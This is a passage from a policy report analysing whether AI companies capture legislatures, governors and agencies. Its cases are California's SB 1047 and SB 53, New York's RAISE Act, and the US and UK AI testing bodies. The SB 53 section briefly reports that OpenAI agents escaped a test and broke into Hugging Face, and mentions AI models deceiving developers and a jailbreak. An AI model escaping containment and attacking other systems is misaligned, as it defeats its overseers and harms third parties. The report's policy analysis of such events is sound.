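| Ordinary members of the Parliament | 0.7 |
| National diplomats in the Council, which represents member governments | 1.2 (no clear difference) |
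| Regulatory agencies | 2.3 |

If 30 percent of non-business groups lobbied regulatory agencies at least once a month, an odds ratio of 2.3 would mean that about 49 percent of comparable business groups did.

This is some of the best evidence that companies have less competition at agencies. At least half of the groups had not approached a regulatory agency in the previous year. Pakull and colleagues suggest that the Commission encourages civil society groups to take part early, and funds some of them, so they have little money left when agencies start to apply the law. That is plausible, but the survey didn't follow any group from a law's proposal to its application. Business groups may also care more about technical rules because they have to obey them.

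The results for the Parliament show that treating a legislature as a single venue can mislead. Business groups concentrated on rapporteurs, who draft the Parliament's position on a bill, while other groups focused more on ordinary members. An AI safety group could therefore meet with legislators more often than a company does and still have less access to the rapporteur.

Pakull and colleagues also describe Andreas Dür and Gemma Mateo's study of contacts between interest groups and policymakers in five European countries. Business associations had better access to executive bodies than other groups did, but no significant advantage with legislatures.

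Albareda, Saz-Carranza and colleagues (2022), in *Lobbying the executive branch*, looked at who actually got meetings. The Commission publishes its senior people's meetings with outsiders, and the study covered 3,359 business groups and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that had at least one between 2014 and 2021. After adjusting for differences such as resources, they estimated the chance that each type of group had met

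- a top civil servant, at 33 percent for business groups and 24 percent for NGOs,
- a commissioner's political adviser, at 81 percent and 76 percent, and
- a commissioner, the Commission's equivalent of a minister, at 56 percent and 55 percent.

Commissioners, their advisers and civil servants all work in the same executive body, and none of them faces voters, so elections can't explain the differences between them. Albareda and colleagues think visibility is a likelier explanation, because commissioners are public figures who want to look impartial, while few people know who the advisers and civil servants are. They also suggest that commissioners may use their advisers to meet companies discreetly, in which case commissioners are less even-handed than they appear.

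Albareda and colleagues recorded only whether a group had ever met each type of official, so a company with 50 meetings counted the same as an NGO with one. The register also leaves out informal contacts. Still, their results add to those of the survey, in which business groups were no more likely than others to seek access to the Commission's departments. The difference may arise because civil servants accept more of the requests they get from business, or because the survey left out individual companies.

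### Political spending and safety inspections

A company can also spend money on politicians to influence an agency. De Figueiredo (2024) describes a line of research on groups that lobby legislators for this purpose. For example, Gordon and Hafer (2005) argue in *Flexing Muscle* that companies use political spending partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. In their model, large political donors comply with the rules less than small donors do, yet the agency monitors them less. They tested this on nuclear power and found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission monitored plants more lightly when the operators spent more on politics.

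Suppose an AI agency has 120 days of staff time for inspections. Inspecting a company takes 10 days, and defending the findings takes another 30 if the company fights them. The agency could inspect 12 companies that cooperate or three that fight. If a company's political spending convinces the agency that it will fight, officials have a reason to inspect other companies instead, and the company that spent the money can take more risks.

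The money in this example changes no votes in Congress, and the company doesn't have to send the agency any comments, so studies of votes or comments would miss the effect.

The nuclear result is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that political spending caused the lighter monitoring. Operators that spend heavily on politics may differ in other ways, such as having more lawyers or more experience running plants. But the result is the most direct evidence here that money spent on politicians can affect how closely an agency enforces safety rules. Anyone running an AI agency after the 2026 elections would know which companies and executives had spent millions on those elections.

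### Two broad studies of AI policy

Neither of the two broadest studies of industry influence on AI policy compares legislatures with agencies. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who talked mostly about channels of influence. Besides agenda-setting and direct advocacy, the experts mentioned academic capture in 10 interviews, information management in nine, and cultural capture through status in seven. A company that funds academic research may influence both a senator and an agency scientist who read it. The counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any decision, and an expert could mention a weak channel because it is easy to observe.

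Birhane and her colleagues' study has a different problem, because they chose 100 news articles about four events, none of which involved an agency applying a law to a particular company. Three were international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, where governments made declarations but no legislature or agency wrote a binding rule. The fourth was the final negotiation of the EU's AI Act between the Parliament, the member governments and the Commission. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they sorted their 249 cases into 27 mechanisms, and the most common included attempts to spread the idea that regulation stifles innovation.

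News articles would also be a poor way to compare legislatures with agencies, even if the events had been better suited to the comparison. Reporters are more likely to cover a senator who changes position on a bill than an agency official who accepts a shorter safety test, so counting their stories would tend to make legislatures look more captured, whether or not they were.

### A study that could rank the venues

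To find out which venue companies influence more easily, researchers would have to follow the same kinds of request in both. They could do this in five steps:

1. Choose questions that either a legislature or an agency could settle, such as how long a company must test a model before releasing it.
2. Record what each company wants before anyone publishes a bill or a proposed rule. Otherwise the study will miss concessions that officials make in advance.
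3. Compare these requests with what happened, including cases in which the legislature or agency did nothing.
4. Estimate how much each concession benefited the company and harmed the public.
5. Look for cases in which something other than the companies' own choice determined the venue.

The fourth step matters because success rates alone can be misleading. Suppose companies win six of ten requests at an agency and two of ten in a legislature. If each win costs the public $10 million at the agency and $200 million in the legislature, the total cost is $60 million at the agency and $400 million in the legislature, even though the success rates make the agency look three times as easy to influence.

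The fifth step is probably the hardest, because companies take each request to the venue where they expect to win, so a high success rate may show only that they choose well. Court rulings can help when they move a question from an agency to Congress, as the Supreme Court's tobacco ruling did in 2000. Researchers can then compare what an industry got from the agency with what it later got from legislators on the same subject. But companies often bring these lawsuits themselves, and public opinion may change in the meantime, so researchers would need many such cases.

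If some American state legislatures write AI testing rules into their statutes and others leave them to agencies, researchers could also compare which states' rules end up closer to what the companies asked for. The states would have to be similar in other ways, since a legislature that trusts its agencies may also be tougher on industry. There are too few state laws on frontier AI for a statistical study, but researchers can already trace how individual bills changed and who asked for the changes.

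## AI safety bills in California and New York

Legislators in California and New York passed bills that would have banned the release of AI models posing an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe, but neither state has such a ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill in 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's in December 2025, after legislators agreed to remove the ban.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

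State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, passed the California Senate in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) describes the June version. That version required developers to write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack causing mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and barred them from releasing a model that did pose such a risk. A new office, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' yearly certifications, accredit auditors and, from 2027, adjust how much computing power brought a model under the law.

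Trade groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. In July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It objected that the state could sue a company for failing to give reasonable assurance even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic argued that AI safety was so new that officials might well require the wrong precautions. It also wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division from the bill, which it said would have a vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models. Under Anthropic's alternative, each company would publish a protocol of its own design. If a catastrophe followed, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the company had taken "reasonable care".

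Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the groups that sponsored the bill, explains the changes. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether it had taken such care. They eliminated the Frontier Model Division and gave its three most important duties to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. They also allowed the state to seek penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.

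Calvin's reason for the new standard is that models can behave in ways nobody foresees, and that courts already know how to apply "reasonable care". He attributes the end of the Division to people who worried about institutional overhead. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a TechCrunch report that many of the changes came after Anthropic's suggestions, and the wording of Anthropic's letter supports this. But in a second letter, to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) called the new text "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Developers still had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days. The state could also now issue binding rules for auditors.

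The change of standard would have mattered most when the available tests were poor. Suppose that 1 in 50 models has a dangerous capability, and that the best tests find it half the time. If a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is still about 1 in 100. Under the original bill, the attorney general could argue that this wasn't reasonable assurance. Under the amended bill, the developer could answer that it had used the best tests available, as any careful company would. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* concludes that the amendment probably meant less rigour in safety and more legal certainty.

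The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still forbade a developer to make a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. So the amendments weakened what a developer had to show in advance but kept the state's limit on the risk itself.

### Newsom's veto

The amendments didn't satisfy most of the bill's opponents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had written to Senator Scott Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. OpenAI came out against it later that month, and Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the company had not criticised a single provision. Eight of California's members of Congress had also intervened, which was unusual for a state bill, and House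 Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote after the amendments that substantial problems remained.

Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for the veto. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it might give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when no one was using the model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and he appointed a group of experts to advise on them.

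Newsom's first reason for vetoing SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, fits badly with his signing SB 53 a year later. SB 53 has the same limit, and it puts its heaviest duties on big companies. Neither bill covers a small company with a dangerous specialised model. Newsom could reasonably reply that a law that only requires disclosure gives the public less false security than one that promises to keep dangerous models off the market, but that is an argument for lighter rules, not for covering more models.

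### What SB 53 requires instead

Wiener built SB 53 on the expert group's recommendations. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, report critical safety incidents, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The law also protects some whistleblowers. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

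SB 53 lets a company choose its own risk tolerance and relies on critics, customers and investors to object. A company could state in its plan that it accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 200 people, and it would comply with the law as long as it published the plan, followed it and told the truth about its tests. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that the risk was unreasonable.

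SB 53 is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, when it asked that enforcement before any harm occurs mostly cover honesty and transparency. The law also gives companies 15 days to report incidents, a deadline Anthropic had sought in SB 1047 but did not get. But SB 53 does not include Anthropic's proposal that a company with a poor safety plan share liability for a catastrophe.

San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that amendments in SB 53's last weeks in the legislature cut the fines, narrowed the whistleblower protections, relaxed the reporting duties and removed third-party audits. Technology lobbyists had complained to Wiener about early drafts. Anthropic, the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, spent $200,000 on lobbying over it. The public cannot tell who asked for each amendment. Wiener did not answer the newspaper's request for his correspondence with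 industry, and California law lets legislators keep it secret.

The maximum fines in California's AI safety bills fell sharply in a year. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 allowed a fine for a first violation of up to 10 percent of what the developer had spent on the model, excluding labour, or $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion. SB 53 sets the maximum at $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost.

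SB 53's reporting rule failed in its first important case. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires a report only after a death or injury, with an exception for a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The attack might well have met the threshold in SB 1047.

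### New York's ban on dangerous releases

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. According to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

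A governor of New York can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill and can sign it on condition that the legislature amends it soon afterwards. Kathy Hochul did both with the RAISE Act. In December she sent the bill back with its text crossed out and replaced by wording nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. After a short negotiation, she signed the original bill on December 19, and in March 2026 she signed the amendment that rewrote it.

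*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the two texts. The table shows the main differences.

| | As signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but developers must publish a safety plan and risk assessments |
| Size of disaster | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
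| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblowers | A section protecting employees and contractors | Section removed |
| Supervision | The state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The amended law covers smaller disasters than the original did, but it now requires developers only to explain how they handle the risk of such disasters.

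The sponsors won some things back. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul's first offer gave companies 15 days to report an incident and required a report only if one had definitely happened. The final text requires a report within 72 hours, even if a company only reasonably believes that an incident has happened. Safety plans must also explain in detail how a company "handles" risks, instead of how it "approaches" them, as Hochul had proposed.

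The most important gain was probably the new office. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the financial regulator can make rules to implement the law "as needed", a broad power that California didn't give its agency. Large developers must register with the office and pay its running costs. The office may be able to demand more reports than the statute lists, but it probably can't restore the ban by regulation, because the legislature deliberately removed it.

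### The pressure on Albany

AI companies and start-ups had urged Hochul to make the bill more like SB 53. They argued that the states should have uniform rules so that companies would know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. Hochul gave a similar reason when she signed the bill, praising "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". In her signing memo, she added that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

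The campaign against the bill also targeted the public. The San Francisco Public Press, drawing partly on other outlets' reporting, reported that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $100,000 on digital ads and texted New Yorkers that the bill would destroy jobs. The super PAC Leading the Future ran ads against Bores, whose campaign for Congress it later opposed, and donated to Hochul's re-election campaign. Hochul also travelled to San Francisco to raise money with help from one of the super PAC's main backers and the president of Tech:NYC, an industry group that had lobbied against the bill.

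Supporters of the bill gave Hochul money too. In October, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that raised nearly $250,000 for her campaign from a crowd that included AI experts and software engineers. Of 79 letters to legislators, 73 backed the bill, and a poll found that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported it.

Gounardes said that he "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiation and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. But he also told City & State that the sponsors had fought off technology investors' attempt to write their own safety law and had passed the strongest law in the country. He had reason to give both accounts, since he had given up a great deal and still wanted credit for the result. His description of the governor's position is more useful because Axios independently reported what was in her draft.

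### Whether this was capture

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is whether the industry deliberately helped to cause a loss to the public. Some of the four main decisions meet it better than others.

The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 are the clearest case of influence. Anthropic requested specific changes in writing, explained why it wanted them, and got many of the changes within a month. Harm to the public is much harder to show. Anthropic had a fair point that a state office might require precautions that didn't work, since Anthropic's own safety policy had turned out to be ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product. "Reasonable care" was also a standard judges understood. Some of the amendments may have improved the bill.

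The main difficulty is establishing what caused the veto. Many companies and investors wanted it, but so did prominent Democrats in Congress, and Newsom had his own worries about a technology in which California leads. Limited evidence was a reasonable basis for caution in 2024. Anthropic, which was asking for regulation, accepted that models at the time were in most cases not yet capable of catastrophic harm. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared.

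Anthropic's second letter is some evidence that the veto was a mistake. The company would have had to obey the law, yet it thought the burden was manageable and the benefits probably outweighed the costs. But it wasn't neutral, because it already had a safety policy and would have gained if slower rivals had been forced to adopt one.

Lobbyists tried to weaken SB 53, and the late changes moved the bill towards what they wanted. But without the correspondence, nobody can separate their effect from Wiener's wish for a bill that Newsom would sign. Wiener had just lost one bill to a veto, and he might have weakened SB 53 even if nobody had asked him to.

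The RAISE Act comes closest to passing the test. The companies asked for the text of California's law, and Governor Hochul proposed it almost word for word. The close match shows only that her staff copied that law, which both companies and Governor Newsom's expert group had helped shape. Hochul might have copied it without any lobbying, to save companies from complying with two sets of rules or to present a common front against President Trump, who was about to order federal challenges to state AI laws.

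Her stated reasons explain only some of the changes. Uniformity can't explain why New York removed its whistleblower section, since California's law has one. New York legislators may have thought the state's general whistleblower law was enough. Uniform rules also didn't have to be weak, because California could have brought its rules closer to New York's.

The complaint about vagueness is stronger. A developer can't tell from the phrase "unreasonable risk" whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100 people is acceptable. But Hochul could have asked the legislature to add a numerical threshold, or to let the new office define the term through notice and comment. Dropping the ban removed the vague limit without adding a clearer one. The replacement text is hardly more precise, since it defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one.

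Lobbying probably made a difference in New York, but the public record doesn't show how much. It would help to know whether Hochul's office had planned to use California's text before the companies suggested it.

Capture also has to last. After the escapes of 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the recommendations released in November. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This fits Newsom's 2024 claim that he was waiting for evidence and Culpepper's theory equally well, because the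 incidents both supplied evidence and drew public attention. The recommendations aren't law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so enacting them will be up to others.

### Where governors belong in the comparison

In both states, the legislature passed a bill with a ban on unreasonable risk, and an elected governor either stopped the bill or had the ban removed. These cases are hard to use in a comparison between legislatures and agencies because a governor is neither.

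Large majorities voted for the ban in both bills despite heavy lobbying, which could be taken as evidence that legislatures are hard to capture. But Wiener weakened SB 1047 as it came out of an Assembly committee, SB 53 lost its audits before it reached Newsom, and New York's legislators voted for the amendment that gutted their own bill. Legislators were also bargaining under the threat of a veto. California's legislature needs two thirds of each house to override one, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate but was five short in the Assembly.

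Governors, like legislators, need votes and campaign money, so Grossman and Helpman's model could apply to both. The governor may be the easier target, because a company has to persuade only one person instead of a majority in two chambers. Hochul's negotiation also had none of the procedures that Croley values in agencies. There was no public comment on her draft, and she didn't have to answer the 73 letters in favour of the bill. If the comparison is between elected and appointed officials, as in Alesina and Tabellini's model, these cases are evidence against the elected ones.

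These cases don't show that an agency would have done better, since no agency got to decide the same question. Anthropic's objection to the Frontier Model Division suggests that at least one company expected a new regulator to be hard to control, as Bernstein would have predicted of a young agency. Anthropic worried that the Division might follow its own "opinions or political agenda", and a company wouldn't fear that from an office it expected to capture.

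New York's new office may offer a better test. It opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Theta Lake isn't a frontier AI firm, so his background is weak evidence of whether he will favour the companies he oversees. If the office proposes stricter reporting rules, the companies that lobbied Hochul over the statute will probably lobby it too, and researchers could compare what they get from the office with what they got from Hochul.

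## The United States government's AI testing centre

The federal government has had an office for testing AI models since 2023. Unlike New York's office, which can write rules for the companies it oversees, the federal office can't write binding rules or stop a company from releasing a model. During 2026 it also lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish.

The Commerce Department created the office as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a statement in which Lutnick said, "Innovators will no longer be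 limited by these standards." The institute had no power to limit anyone. By October 2026 the office had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

### Testing by agreement

NIST's official description of the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, calls it "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. The centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, tests their models for capabilities that might threaten national security, and helps write guidelines and voluntary standards. It also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The Atomic Energy Commission likewise both promoted and regulated an industry, though unlike the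 centre it could refuse a licence.

OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the centre since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it a version of the model with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do without them.

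If the testers find that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the company can fix the problem, release the model anyway, or decline to submit its next one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings. The testers could pressure a company by publishing their findings, but only if the government lets them.

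### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about one eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. By its count, the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

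Pay makes the shortage worse because most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000 a year, while Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. If the centre paid $400,000 per person to compete with them, its $10 million would cover 25 people and leave nothing for computers.

The centre has still hired some well-regarded researchers. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend. Most people with this experience gained it at the companies the centre tests, so the centre recruits from a small pool and may later lose staff to those companies. The research on patent examiners and SEC lawyers suggests that hoping for a job at one of these companies could make a tester either more lenient or more thorough.

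In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would give the centre a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The draft he wrote with Lori Trahan would have authorised $100 million for the centre. Transformer reported that some legislators wanted the committee's bill to come closer to that amount, but a House rule limited it to $20 million. Congress therefore bears much of the responsibility for the centre's shortage of money, as it does for the understaffing of the export-control bureau that Ball describes.

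### April to November 2026

Commerce chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. Burns started on Monday, April 20, and the White House forced him out that Thursday. According to a Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot (2026), officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, and some senior White House officials had not heard about the choice in advance. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Commerce said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

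His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On May 5 the centre announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the announcement disappeared from NIST's website within days. Staff had to take the page down without being told why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for the government to review advanced models up to 30 days before their wider release. The order made the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responsible for designing classified cybersecurity tests. Some officials thought this duplicated work the centre was already doing. The same week, OpenAI called on the government to strengthen the centre.

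A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

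On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone within hours. Officials later said the reason was a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Commerce lifted the last restrictions on June 30 after private negotiations.

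The centre seems to have tested the model only days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. The government in effect decided how much risk to tolerate from a frontier model without a vote in Congress or a public standard.

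Members of Congress from both parties objected to the secrecy. On June 26 the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible. He argued in his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models. On August 3 five Democratic senators asked in a letter (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) who decides whether a model is too dangerous, by what standard, what part the centre plays, and how a company could challenge a decision.

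Fall resigned on July 20 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary and that it expected to name a successor within weeks. In August Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to explain the loss of both directors, the deleted page and the blocked reports.

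In October a White House official said that three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In early November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The centre still had no permanent director.

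### What the centre still publishes

The centre published some work after the order to stop, so news reports that it "stopped publishing" are too sweeping. On July 17, more than a month after the order, it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese model. Less than a week later it published a joint study with the British institute on Kimi K3, another Chinese model. NIST also lists later work on a third Chinese model, and guidance on how companies should prepare for incidents while training and testing AI.

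The public learns much less about American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. Readers can't tell which company's model came closest to finishing the attack. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the figures measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get from them.

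The centre was already publishing selectively before June 2026. Its publications list includes tests of unreleased models that it ran jointly with Britain during the Biden years, but the model evaluations listed since the 2025 renaming are mostly of Chinese models. The June order may therefore have kept fewer reports from the public than the headlines implied, though nobody outside the government knows what the centre would have published without it.

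### Industry, the president or incapacity

Someone who suspects that industry has captured the centre can point to its dependence on companies for access, its official role as their contact in government, and its silence about individual American models. That silence benefits companies that don't want bad test results made public. According to Transformer, a White House economic adviser also pressed for industry-friendly terms during the dispute over Anthropic's models.

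But none of the reports identifies a company that asked for the publication halt or for either director's removal, so the case fails the part of Carpenter and Moss's test that requires deliberate action by the industry. OpenAI publicly asked for a stronger centre, and Burns lost the job partly because of his connection to an AI company. OpenAI's request is only modest evidence against capture, because a better-funded centre that can't block a release would place little burden on OpenAI and might help companies argue that states don't need their own AI laws.

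Presidential control explains most of the dated events better than industry capture does. The White House removed Burns, and its officials ordered the halt and are taking over supervision of the centre's staff. In August the Commerce Department also removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. Senate Banking Committee correspondence (2026) criticises the revised policy for dropping promises not to suppress, delay or alter data. The change seems more closely connected to a dispute over census data than to AI, but a letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026) notes that the department also oversees NIST.

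The White House had some defensible reasons. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, and the NSA knows more about secret cyber threats than a small civilian office. One White House official blamed the decision to move staff on poor coordination with Commerce. Some people also think the centre could get more attention and money if it were closer to the president. These reasons are a weaker explanation for deleting a page that only announced three agreements.

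The president's officials disagreed, so treating "the president" as a single actor is also a simplification. The Next Web describes a fight between the Commerce Department, security officials who wanted intelligence agencies to do the testing, and aides who thought regulation would slow the industry down. An AI company that wanted to influence the result could have gone to a friendly adviser, so it would have had little reason to lobby the testers.

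According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Wall Street Journal reported that concerns raised with the White House by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, led to the order against Anthropic's models. Amazon's motive is hard to guess because it has invested in Anthropic and also builds competing models. The order lowered the government's tolerance for risk, but one phone call or meeting may have done more to bring it about than the centre's own tests. If another company used the same access to get a dangerous model approved, that could be capture through the president, and studies of comments or agency hiring would miss it.

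The centre might fail to find problems simply because it lacks capacity. It has little money and no permanent leader, and it competes for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Moving its work elsewhere may not help much, since the Brennan Center reports that CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the new classified tests, has lost a third of its staff. But a lack of money doesn't explain why officials would stop the centre from releasing work it had already done. The government also chose some of this incapacity, since the White House removed one director and Congress set the budget.

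### Former lab employees as regulators

Burns's removal seems to have had more to do with Anthropic's quarrel with the administration than with conflicts of interest in general. Removing a former Anthropic researcher could be a sensible precaution, since he might trust old colleagues too readily, hope to return to the company, still own shares in it, or be too hard on its rivals. But an administration worried about these conflicts would presumably apply the same rule to everyone, and Christiano, who came from OpenAI, was still in his post in July. The Post also reported that officials were concerned about Anthropic in particular.

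A general ban on former lab employees would also leave the centre with fewer qualified people to hire. Suppose that 100 people could design a good test for dangerous behaviour in a new model, that 70 of them have worked for a frontier AI firm, and that 20 of those 70 would go easy on a former employer. Banning all 70 would also exclude the 50 who would have been fair. The remaining 30 may never have seen how a company trains its models or which tests it chooses not to run.

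If the centre were banned from hiring from the industry, its testers would have fewer friends and conflicts of interest there, but they would have to rely more on what companies told them, as the FAA relied on Boeing over the 737 MAX. A ban makes more sense for jobs that involve deciding whether a risk is acceptable than for jobs that involve looking for dangers, which require more inside knowledge. Keeping testers away from their former employer's models would lose less expertise than a ban, but there are so few frontier firms that even this could leave a small team short of people.

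### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute shares several of the American centre's weaknesses. It has no direct regulatory power and depends on companies for access to unreleased models. It also hires from AI companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, used to work at OpenAI. The institute pays less than frontier AI companies do, and has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, close to the American federal pay limit.

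Yet the British institute seems to get more done. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the companies' safety reports listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, according to Transformer. This measure is imperfect because the companies choose what to put in those reports and some American findings may be classified. The British institute has also published more about the models it tests, including a 2025 report on trends across more than 30 of them, and it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

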